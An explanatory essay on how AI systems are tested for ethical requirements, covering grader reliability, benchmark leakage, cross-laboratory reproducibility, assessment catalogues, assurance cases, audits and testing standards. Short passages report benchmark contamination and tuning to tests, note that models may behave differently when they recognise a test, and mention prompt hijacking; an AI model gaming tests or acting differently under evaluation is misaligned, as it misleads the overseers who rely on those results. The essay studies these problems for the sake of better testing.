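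Disagreement was higher still in an exercise by nine governments' institutes and offices, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Two models graded agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted it as a failure, but some model graders passed it because the agent had not finished. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a tester comparing languages could mistake a weakness of the grader for a weakness of the agent.

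Simple agreement can mislead in the same way as accuracy did for melanoma, because a grader that approves everything will agree with people on every harmless answer. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which would be zero for that grader. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, GPT-4o's verdicts on 3,000 answers had a kappa of 0.64 with those of human annotators. *RAG-Safety-Bench* reached 0.90 to 0.92.

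A grader can also be consistent but wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of scoring the same 2,160 runs by AI agents. When a language model graded a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring on only 56.2 per cent of runs. Either at least one of the two is often wrong or they measure different things, and running the grader again would not show which.

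Other graders are less consistent. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), regrading the same medical answers on another day changed the verdict for about 13 per cent of pairs, though the overall conclusions stayed the same. Random errors of this kind largely cancel out in an average, but a grader's general leniency shifts the average itself. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that a model's rate of appropriate answers could differ by about 20 percentage points depending on which of four graders was used. It also found signs that GPT-5.5 graded a model from its own provider more leniently, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure.

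Graders' errors matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.5 per cent of all answers, more than three times the true rate. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of harmful answers caught − false alarm rate).

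In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2 per cent again. But if the tester assumes a false alarm rate of 4 per cent, the estimate is 3.3 per cent, and at 6 per cent it is 0.7 per cent. A check of the grader against 100 human verdicts is far too small to distinguish between these false alarm rates. For rare harms, it is better to have people read every flagged answer and a large sample of the rest.

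Human raters make mistakes too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed when they rated chatbots' answers about mental health. The extent and subject of their disagreement varied between chatbots. If two careful experts cannot agree whether an answer is harmful, the criterion may need rewriting before anyone automates it.

### Leaked questions and gaming

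If a model has seen the test questions in training, its score may reflect memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for this in four publicly available base models, which developers use as a starting point for other systems. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer, and neither had been in the prompt.

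ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a typing error in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over all the benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. But the strict matching rule also misses any memorised question that a model reproduces in different words.

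A provider can also produce the effect on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added three copies of six benchmarks to a small model's training data. The model scored 10.8 points higher on average than a version trained on clean data. These benchmarks test ability, but a provider could do the same with a published set of paired CVs. The system would learn to treat those pairs equally but might still treat other applicants unequally.

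A developer can also tune a system to a test without having the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had slightly changed. The success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, but a large drop is a reason to check whether the system was tuned to the test. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

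The obvious remedy is to keep test questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026), NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. But outsiders cannot check a secret test for faults, and Desai and colleagues could explain the problem with BBQ only because they could read its questions. Testers can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by writing new questions for each round and publishing the old ones afterwards. This takes fairly little work for paired CVs, because a program can generate them from current job advertisements.

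### When two laboratories test the same system

A result that only one team can obtain is a poor basis for a legal decision. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes ran one of the few direct checks of whether two teams get the same result. Both institutes tested the same three agents on the same office tasks, such as welcoming new employees by email without revealing their predecessors' passwords, but each built its own software for running the tests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round with different agents and revised tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent met every applicable safety criterion.

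| Round and agent | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First round, A | 57% | 35% |
| First round, B | 36% | 14% |
| First round, C | 14% | 3% |
| Second round, Singapore's tasks, A | 52% | 57% |
| Second round, Singapore's tasks, B | 100% | 98% |
| Second round, Singapore's tasks, C | 55% | 47% |
| Second round, Korea's tasks, A | 46% | 40% |
| Second round, Korea's tasks, B | 60% | 53% |
| Second round, Korea's tasks, C | 37% | 38% |

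In the first round, both institutes ranked the agents in the same order, but with a pass mark of 50 per cent, agent A would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups. In the second round, their safety results differed by at most eight points, roughly what chance alone could produce with about 60 runs per figure. The closer agreement may be due partly to the new agents. The institutes agreed less on whether agents did the work correctly. On Singapore's tasks, agent B met all the correctness criteria in 58 per cent of runs at one institute and 35 per cent at the other.

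An agent that fails early can look safe because it never reaches the risky step. In Korea's first round, 82 per cent of the safety criteria did not apply to agent C for this reason. Two laboratories that treat such cases differently will report different safety scores for identical behaviour.

Even simple question-and-answer tests can be hard to reproduce. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared reruns of three models with the official records of HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. In one benchmark, the reruns and the official runs used different examples, although both followed the same recipe. In another, about 92 per cent of the individual scores matched. When Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's, the correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four where the required answer format caused problems. A written method therefore has to specify the test cases,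 the exact prompts, the settings, the grader and how to handle incomplete runs.

### What a mature test method has to show

Five kinds of evidence would justify calling a test method mature. The examples are for a test that swaps names on CVs, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Criterion | Evidence for the name-swapping test |
|---|---|
| Validity | Systems that do badly on it also disadvantage real applicants, including when they are equally good at matching people to jobs |
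| Repeatability | Ten repetitions by one laboratory stay within one percentage point |
| Agreement between laboratories | Eight laboratories follow the written method, stay within three points and reach the same verdict |
| Known error rates | The developers of the method know how often it passes a faulty system and fails a sound one |
| Resistance to gaming | A team that tries to raise the score without making the system fairer does not succeed |

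Repeatability takes the least work to establish and is the easiest to overrate, as shown by the grader whose repeat gradings matched 98 per cent of the time. Error rates take more work, but testers can measure them by planting faults. For example, they could build 50 versions of a ranking system with a hidden penalty for certain names and 50 without, then have a laboratory test all 100 without telling it which is which. The penalties should vary in size, because almost any test will detect a large one.

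Suppose the test catches 90 per cent of faulty systems and wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound ones. If one in ten systems on the market is faulty, then out of 1,000 systems the test will fail 90 faulty and 90 sound ones. A fail result is therefore correct only half the time and should lead to a closer investigation before anyone bans the product. Of the 820 systems that pass, only ten are faulty, or about 1 per cent. If half the systems on the market were faulty, that share would rise to 10 per cent.

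Name swapping is probably closer to maturity than most tests of ethical requirements. Testers can easily repeat it, plant the faults it is meant to detect, and keep generating new CVs. It still needs a trial across several laboratories, and evidence that its scores predict what happens to real applicants. Even then, the evidence would apply only to the languages, occupations and kinds of system tested. For example, a method that works for accountants' CVs in English may fail for nurses' CVs in Polish.

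## From test results to a verdict

Suppose the ranking system does well when testers swap names, recruiters catch 28 of 40 planted errors, and nobody has checked whether one applicant can see another's data. Someone still has to decide whether an employer may use it. An average would hide the missing privacy test, so the assessor needs another way to weigh such different results. One option is an assessment catalogue, a long structured questionnaire. Another is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The provider can prepare either one itself, or an outsider can audit the system.

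### The assessment catalogue

The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, from a German research institute, covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessment has four main steps.

1. The assessor describes the system and its boundaries, then rates the damage it could do in each dimension as low, medium or high. Dimensions rated low need no further work. (Reliability cannot be rated low.)
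2. For each remaining dimension, the assessor analyses the risks and sets criteria, with target values where possible. The catalogue lists common metrics but prescribes no thresholds, because a limit that suits one application may be too lax for another.
3. The assessor gathers documents, test reports and descriptions of processes to show that the system meets the criteria.
4. The assessor judges whether the remaining risk in each dimension is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable, and then looks at all the dimensions together.

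A system fails if the risk in any examined dimension is unacceptable, and passes if every risk is negligible. A risk in between may remain only if reducing it would do damage in another dimension. For example, a lender might choose a slightly less accurate credit model because its staff can understand it. The lender could justify the lost accuracy by citing transparency, but not if the model was less accurate because of cheap data.

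*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes the catalogue as the most comprehensive guideline of its kind, but cumbersome. To find all its data requirements, a developer has to look through all six dimensions. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, found that the questions occasionally repeated one another and came with little guidance on how to answer them. The questions concern documentation and never address the code directly. This helps a company keep its code secret, but it also means an assessor can complete the questionnaire without running the system.

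In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) propose using the catalogue for job-matching platforms and dividing the findings into serious and minor ones. A serious finding, such as a candidate profile with missing information or a fairness metric beyond a preset threshold, stops the process until someone corrects the problem. A minor finding, such as a recurring difference in how a chatbot records the skills of different groups, goes into a log and informs later fairness thresholds. The log also needs a limit, because otherwise a small disadvantage could stay there uncorrected for years.

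### A system that passed its makers' assessment

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald applied the catalogue to software that classifies emotions from faces. The software was part of RIOT, an art installation whose film changes depending on whether the viewer looks angry, afraid, calm or surprised. In their first attempt, in 2025, the researchers assessed the original software from its documents. They concluded that its reliability could be certified after more testing and documentation, but that its fairness could not, because nobody had properly analysed possible bias. The developers were no longer working on the software, so nobody could fix the problems. For the second attempt, the researchers rebuilt the software and tested it themselves.

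The rebuilt baseline was right 53.88 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four emotions. The old documents had reported accuracy but not confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer. Average confidence turned out to be about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent of a model that considers all four emotions equally likely. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities p₁ to p₄:

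H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄).

Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one emotion and ln 4, or 1.386, if it spreads the probability evenly across the four emotions. The baseline's entropy was 1.38.

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the baseline was not dependable. Its confidence scores were almost useless, because an operator could not have used them to filter out doubtful cases. But it chose the right emotion more than twice as often as random guessing would, so its confidence scores greatly understated its accuracy. The training method may explain part of this, because it rewarded the right proportions among the model's four outputs and ignored their overall size. If the researchers used softmax, the usual formula for turning outputs into probabilities, outputs of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 would give a confidence of 27 per cent and outputs of 1, 0, 0 and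 0 would give 48 per cent, although the model would choose the same emotion in both cases.

The researchers then built a larger network, added photographs from a third collection, and used software to label each face by sex, race and age.

| | Baseline | Improved version | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% | At least 60% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% | None |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 | None |
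| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not measured | 3.56 points | None |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 points | None |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 45.61% | None |

They concluded that the improved version met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

#### Whether it earned the pass

The people who built the system also set its limits, and they give no reason for choosing 60 per cent, which falls conveniently between the old result and the new one. *Facial Emotion Recognition (FER)*, a software project, reports 73.28 per cent on one of the same photo collections with seven emotions, which is usually harder than four. *Beyond Accuracy* (Fromberg, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) notes that such systems often exceed 90 per cent in controlled settings. A limit of 60 per cent is therefore undemanding. It may still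 be reasonable for an art installation, where a mistake only sends the film in an odd direction, but the assessors should have made that argument when they set the limit.

Part of the improvement may also come from changes in the data. The improved version's test photographs included the new collection, and the researchers had halved the number of calm faces. The improved version's confidence is also now about ten points higher than its accuracy. The catalogue lists unrealistic uncertainty estimates as a reliability risk, so the rise from 27 to 78.7 per cent should not count as entirely a gain.

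The fairness verdict is weaker. The model was wrong about 30 per cent of Caucasian faces and roughly 38 per cent of African-American faces. Autischer and colleagues call this gap acceptable without stating what gap would have been too large. The true gap may be larger because software estimated each person's race.

For people aged 70 or over, the model was wrong more than half the time. Autischer and colleagues explain that they could not find more photographs of older people, who are not the installation's main audience, and that this would have to be solved before the system was put to other uses. The explanation is candid, but a shortage of photographs is not a conflict between two dimensions, so the catalogue's rule does not permit a more than negligible risk here. The assessors could have argued that a badly chosen film scene harms nobody, or limited their approval to viewers under 70.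 The system's pass on fairness is not justified, because they excused its worst result without having set a limit beforehand.

The pass also covers only half of what the catalogue required. For lack of time, the researchers left out two areas that also carried medium risk: autonomy and control, and data protection. They state that their result does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

Construct validity is also a concern, because the labels describe how a face looks, which may differ from what the person feels. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that facial expressions are not reliable signs of particular emotions. A model that predicts every label correctly could therefore still misjudge how a viewer feels.

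### The ethics assurance case

Assurance cases come from safety engineering. British offshore operators have had to write them since the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) extends the method to ethics. Its top-level claim is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated context is ethically acceptable. Here, "ethically acceptable" means that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system.

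Three arguments support the claim. The first is that the system brings benefits, the second that it causes no unjustified harm, and the third that it does not unduly restrict people's autonomy. Each argument produces a table of the system's effects on every group. A fourth argument, about justice, uses these tables to settle conflicts.

1. No group may bear only risks, or receive minimal benefits without compensation for its risks. Nobody's autonomy may be unduly restricted.
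2. The system must not entrench existing inequalities.
3. Specialists and affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss the remaining distribution and adjust it until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. The procedure is adapted from reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of revising principles and judgements until they fit together.

Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical driverless taxi service. If pedestrians risked accidents and gained nothing, the service would fail at the first step. Taxi drivers who might lose their jobs would need retraining or other compensation. In the discussion, residents might agree to the service on condition that the council published air-quality data and reconsidered if the air got worse.

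This approach shows who benefits and who bears the harm, which a comparison of fairness with reliability can leave out. But Porter and colleagues do not say how to measure the importance of a benefit, or how much psychological harm or loss of privacy is tolerable. Participants may also be unable to agree, or their agreement may depend on who attends. Some of the people affected, such as next year's job applicants, cannot attend, so someone else has to represent them.

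#### Starting from users' requirements

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, start from what users require and work backwards from possible losses to their causes. For example, the system might no longer be able to explain its decisions to users because its explanations are wrong. Possible causes include an unsuitable explanation method or unsuitable data. They derive requirements from these causes and assign each one a verification method. One requirement is that the data used to check explanations must resemble the system's real inputs. The supplier provides the evidence, and ethics experts or regulators validate it.

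This approach leaves less room for trade-offs between conflicting requirements than Porter and colleagues' scheme does. For example, a system fails on transparency if it fails on traceability, communication or explainability, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.

The difficulty is who counts as a user. Zhou and Chen define users as people who rely on AI to inform their decisions. In one of their applications, software that shortlists job candidates, the user is therefore the recruiter. Applicants would presumably belong to the general public, which Zhou and Chen leave out of their model of stakeholders' goals. They also require a new explanation if users are dissatisfied with how faithful the old one is. But people's ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them, so a supplier could meet this requirement with a more pleasing explanation that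 is no more accurate.

#### A sketch for the ranking system

The top claim in this invented example is that an employer may use the system to choose which CVs a recruiter reads first when hiring for payroll jobs.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants benefit | The typical wait for an answer fell from 30 days to 12 | Rejected applicants learn no more than before |
| Ethnic origin does not affect the ranking | Name swaps between groups changed the top twenty only 0.4 points more often than swaps within a group | All 2,000 pairs of CVs were in English |
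| Recruiters correct mistakes | They caught 28 of 40 planted errors | They missed 12, and the test avoided the busy season |
| One applicant cannot see another's data | None | Nobody has run the test |
| No group bears risks without benefits | Interviews with 30 applicants | Nobody with a long career gap took part |

The employer can deal with the gap in the second row by restricting the claim to CVs in English. Rewording the claim will not help with the 12 missed errors, so the employer needs either a second reader or a good argument that missing 30 per cent is tolerable. The verdict for now is no, because there is no evidence for the privacy claim.

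People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, and may treat gaps as formalities. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case open. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had failed to stop the case from going through. It therefore makes sense to pay someone to look for flaws in an assurance case before anyone relies on it.

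### The independent audit

In an independent audit, someone outside the company examines the system and reports whether it meets a set of criteria. Auditors may work from the provider's documents, run their own tests, or both. Public audit offices from five European countries have published a guide to auditing machine learning, with a spreadsheet of questions. Autischer and colleagues found the guide less repetitive than the Fraunhofer catalogue but thought it required more expertise. The testing and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) presented an audit catalogue that covers secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection. ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps* describes an audit that continues after release, in which software keeps collecting data from the deployed system and the results determine whether the system receives or loses a certificate.

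| | Catalogue | Ethics assurance case | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Answers, documents and test reports | Claims, evidence and the views of affected people | Documents, access to the system and the auditor's own tests |
| How conflicts are settled | The assessor accepts a risk only if reducing it would do damage elsewhere | Affected groups and specialists negotiate the distribution | The auditor applies the agreed criteria or uses judgement |
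| What comes out | A reasoned verdict on trustworthiness | An argument that others can challenge | A report, and sometimes a certificate |

The methods can be combined. A provider might fill in the catalogue, use the answers as evidence in an assurance case, and have an auditor check both.

### Self-assessment or an outsider

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most listed high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, assess their own systems. Providers of emotion recognition systems may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, they need a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, to assess the system. While those standards are missing, even a complete self-assessment of the RIOT software would not be enough to sell it as a high-risk product.

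The best argument for self-assessment is that assessors have access to the system they are testing. Autischer and colleagues discovered the low confidence scores only after they rebuilt the model, and they could fix what they found. Outside auditors often have much less access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors who can only query a model and read its answers will miss faults that they could find with access to its internals and documentation.

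Self-assessment is also cheaper to repeat after each update. Pymetrics, a hiring software company, paid about $104,000 for an audit by researchers at Northeastern University. The researchers confirmed that the software applied the four-fifths rule as the company claimed, but the audit did not cover whether its games identified good employees. Developers usually know their system better than an auditor does, though they may know less about discrimination law or the people the system affects.

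The main argument against self-assessment is the conflict of interest. A provider that sets its own limits can choose ones its product already meets, and outsiders may not notice. Hiring an auditor does not remove this conflict if the provider chooses and pays the auditor.

The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59 per cent. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. Auditors working under this system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited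 reduced their pollution.

A European breast implant case shows the risk of auditing on paper. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the devices, although they had to act on signs of a fault.

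There is less evidence about AI audits, and it is not encouraging. New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring software for bias. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and reported in 2024 that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software companies. The researchers also found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

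An authority could copy the Gujarat reforms by assigning AI auditors, paying them from a fund that providers finance, and having a second team repeat some of the tests. Dishonest auditors would be harder to catch than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure a chimney's emissions again, because even honest AI auditors may disagree about whether a 7.85-point gap is acceptable. The authority would have to approve the acceptable limits before the audit so that the second team could check the first team's verdict as well as its measurements.

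## What a common testing method would need to cover

An authority can have a second team check an auditor's verdict only if both teams follow the same written method. No published method covers ethical requirements as a whole, but standards bodies and governments have produced large parts of one. A complete method would need nine elements.

- Scope and intended use: a result applies to one version of a product and one purpose. Otherwise an employer could buy a system that passed its tests for shortlisting accountants and use it to decide whom to dismiss.
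- Requirements and affected groups: without a written list, nobody can tell a requirement that the testers dropped from one that never occurred to them. The list has to include people who never use the system themselves.
- Choice of tests by risk: no budget covers everything, so the most thorough tests should go where harm is most likely or most serious.
- Tests of the data, the model and the whole system: a shortage of CVs from older applicants is easiest to spot in the data, while a misleading screen shows up only in the finished product.
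- Test design with stated coverage: a second team needs to know how the first one derived its cases, and a buyer needs to know what it left out.
- Pass criteria fixed beforehand: testers can otherwise excuse a bad result once they have seen it, as happened with the emotion recognition software and older faces.
- Independent testers: people who build a system tend to look for the faults they had in mind while building it.
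- A common form of report: a buyer cannot compare two products if one report gives an average and the other gives the result for the worst-off group.
- Retesting after changes: if the method does not list which changes require which tests, the provider will decide, probably shortly before a release.

### Existing methods

The oldest candidate is ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (TR 29119-11, 2020). It introduces testers to AI-based systems and to techniques such as metamorphic and pairwise testing. One clause, no more than about a page long, covers how to specify ethical requirements. The table below omits the document because it is a technical report, which gives guidelines rather than requirements.

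ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, 2025) sets requirements and applies the general ISO/IEC software testing standards to AI. Britain and Australia have each written testing methods for their own public services. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) comes from a community of British government testers. The Australian government's technical standard for AI includes the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* on test strategy.

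Singapore's AI Verify combines checklists with software tests, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. The foundation's parent body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, has added voluntary guidelines for applications built on language models in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). In 2024, Philipp Guldimann and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI derived COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks for language models, from the EU AI Act.

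| Element | ISO/IEC Part 2 | UK framework | Australian standard | AI Verify | COMPL-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, requirements and groups | Recommends listing stakeholders | 21 quality attributes, realistic conditions | Links tests to requirements and law | 11 principles, 85 criteria | Six principles from the AI Act |
| Choice by risk | Required | More testing for higher risk | Links tests to risks | In the Starter Kit | Same tests for every model |
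| Levels | Data, model, system | Data, model, system | Code, model, system | Model, plus checklists on processes | Model only |
| Design and coverage | Techniques and coverage measures | Techniques and example measures | Recommends defining coverage | Software tests for three principles | 27 fixed benchmarks |
| Pass criteria | Left to the test plan | Targets set during planning | Required, values left open | No pass or fail | Scores without a pass mark |
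| Independence | Separate test data | Outside assessors where applicable | Required to some degree | Self-assessment or outsider | Anyone can run it |
| Report | Standard documents required | Test report with a recommendation | Record of test decisions | Summary report | Scores in one format |
| Retesting | Periodic repeats in use | After every change | Tests during maintenance | Left to the company | Easy to rerun on a new model |

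### Shared steps, different words

In most of these methods, testers start from risk. Under Part 2, they list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each event is, rank the risks and choose a treatment for each. The treatment can be a particular kind of test, or a decision to accept the risk or transfer it to someone else. Testers consider the consequences for the product or the project, as is normal in software engineering.

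This fits ethical requirements less well, because the company that accepts a risk may not be the one it harms. If the system for ranking job applicants marks down CVs by people with dyslexia, the provider can call that risk acceptable and lose nothing. Part 2 offers some protection, since it defines stakeholders broadly enough to include these applicants and treats failure to meet stakeholders' requirements as a major risk. But it only recommends that testers identify the stakeholders. A better starting point for ethics is Boban's principle that the rigour of testing should depend on the possible impact on people and services as well as on the organisation.

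The methods also share the premise that testing the finished product is not enough. Software testers usually work at four levels: units of code, their integration, the whole system, and acceptance by the customer. ISO/IEC adds data quality testing and model testing, which normally come between unit and integration testing. A system with three models needs both kinds of test for each model. The UK framework has a similar scope, with nine modules that range from checks on the data to monitoring after release.

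Vocabulary is less settled. ISO/IEC's 2020 report uses "false positive" to mean an incorrect pass, which lets a faulty system through. ISTQB uses the term for the opposite mistake, in which a test reports a defect that does not exist. If a laboratory reported a 2 per cent false positive rate for its fairness test, a regulator would have to ask which mistake it meant.

The definition of bias also changed between the two ISO/IEC documents. In 2020 it was the distance between a model's prediction and "a desired fair prediction". A tester can calculate this only after someone has decided what would be fair. In Part 2 it is a systematic difference in how certain people or groups are treated. A tester can measure this without deciding what is fair, but the definition also includes differences that may be fair, such as a driving school turning away blind applicants.

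### What the methods leave to checklists, or leave out

The AI Verify toolkit has software tests for three of its 11 principles (fairness, explainability and robustness) and checklists for the other eight, including human agency, accountability and security. The UK framework uses checklists and an ethics panel to assess "ethical compliance". In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 29* requires agencies to verify compliance with the relevant policies, frameworks and legislation, but does not specify a method. Buscemi and colleagues' mapping of the AI Act also consists mostly of controls.

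Boban suggests measuring how often staff override a system, how often someone has to reverse its decisions, and how long it takes to shut it down. Testers should also include ethical failures in the test plan as scenarios, such as a system unfairly denying somebody a service. Both ideas would turn checklist items into tests, though override rates are hard to interpret on their own.

The largest omission is that none of these methods sets a general limit on how unfair a system may be. In the UK framework's sample test result, a system passes on fairness because no disparity exceeds 3 per cent, but that figure is only an illustration. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) stated that the toolkit did not define ethical standards. Australian agencies must define their own pass criteria, and one option is to compare the AI system with a reference system, such as the manual process it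 replaces. A system for ranking job applicants could then pass even if it discriminated as much as the employer's previous recruiters.

It is also unclear who should set the limits. Under the UK framework, technical, policy and legal teams review any disparity that remains after testing, and someone must approve it and give a reason, which makes that person answerable for the decision. But the framework's intended readers range from product managers to outside auditors and include no members of the public, so applicants for a benefit would depend on officials to speak for them.

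### What happened in practice

Guldimann and colleagues ran COMPL-AI on 12 language models. None fully met the requirements the researchers had derived from the Act, and the main weaknesses were in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Reuters reported in October 2024 that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged at least 0.75 out of 1. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 on discriminatory output, and Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 on prompt hijacking, in which an attacker disguises a malicious instruction as a legitimate one.

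Those models are long out of date, so the exercise is now more useful as evidence about the tests than about the models. The researchers found no reliable way to measure explainability. COMPL-AI puts tests of general knowledge and programming under transparency because the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document what their models can do. A provider can therefore improve its transparency results by training a more capable model, without disclosing anything more. COMPL-AI also includes HumanEval, whose problems have leaked, and BBQ, whose scores may partly reflect reasoning ability.

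Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 let each company decide what to test. In the pilot, 16 specialist firms tested 17 applications, nearly all of them already in use. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants found it harder to decide what to test and how to interpret the results than to run the tests. Suitable test data was hard to find for 13 of the 17 applications. Participants mostly built test sets for the particular application and rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content.

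One hospital application summarised patients' medical reports and recommended how to monitor them. An ordinary score for summary quality may give every fact the same weight, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps is useless however good the rest is. The testers therefore added two checks inside the system. The first compared the facts the language model had extracted with an expert's reading, and the second compared the recommendation with the one the medical guideline gives for those facts. If a recommendation was wrong, the testers could see which step had failed. Both checks used simple programs instead of a language model as grader.

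Even a metric with a standard name can measure two different things. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports everything in a summary, or only that nothing in the summary contradicts the source. Suppose an applicant's CV lists five years of work at a bank, and the summary adds that she managed a team there. The summary is faithful in the second sense but not the first. Two laboratories could report different faithfulness scores for the same product for this reason alone.

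AI Verify Foundation also found that ten of the testers used their own proprietary platforms, and some did not want to reveal much about their methods. Most ran only a few hundred test cases. The companies had volunteered, so they may have been more careful than most. They chose which risks to test and were most interested in accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their field, and content safety. The provider of a hiring tool did choose unfair bias, and its tester compared selection rates by sex, race and both together. Participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a scheme to accredit testers.

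### The dispute over a single method

Buyers have the most obvious interest in a common method. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, compares buying a chatbot with buying a car. A car buyer can look up figures that regulators or testing organisations have measured independently. A company that wants a chatbot for insurance claims may have little information except advertising, and struggles even to specify quality requirements when it requests offers. Without an agreed measure, developers also do not know when a system is good enough to release.

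A common method would also help small firms. In the pilot, many tests took the provider and tester 50 to 100 hours in total, and the participants had spent so much time deciding what to test that they had little left for running the tests. A shared method would save much of that design work. A large company can pay specialists to do it, but a start-up with six employees may not know where to begin, or may have to answer a different questionnaire for every customer. (Part 2 costs 159 Swiss francs for 34 pages and relies on other ISO/IEC standards, so free guidance like Britain's and Singapore's matters here.)

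Critics reply that what is ethical depends on context. In the pilot, the provider of a Malaysian customer service chatbot worried about offending local religious and racial sensitivities, which a test written in California would probably miss. A Singaporean health chatbot in the pilot treated content about alcohol as a possible danger to users, but a wine merchant's chatbot has to discuss alcohol. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a British government post about the UK framework, accepts that there is no single way to test AI. ISO/IEC's draft on verification and validation likewise does not specify one approach for all AI systems.

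These examples are convincing objections to a single set of test questions, but weaker objections to a common list of requirements or a common report format. The wine merchant and the health service can both state which content could harm their users, how they looked for it and what they found.

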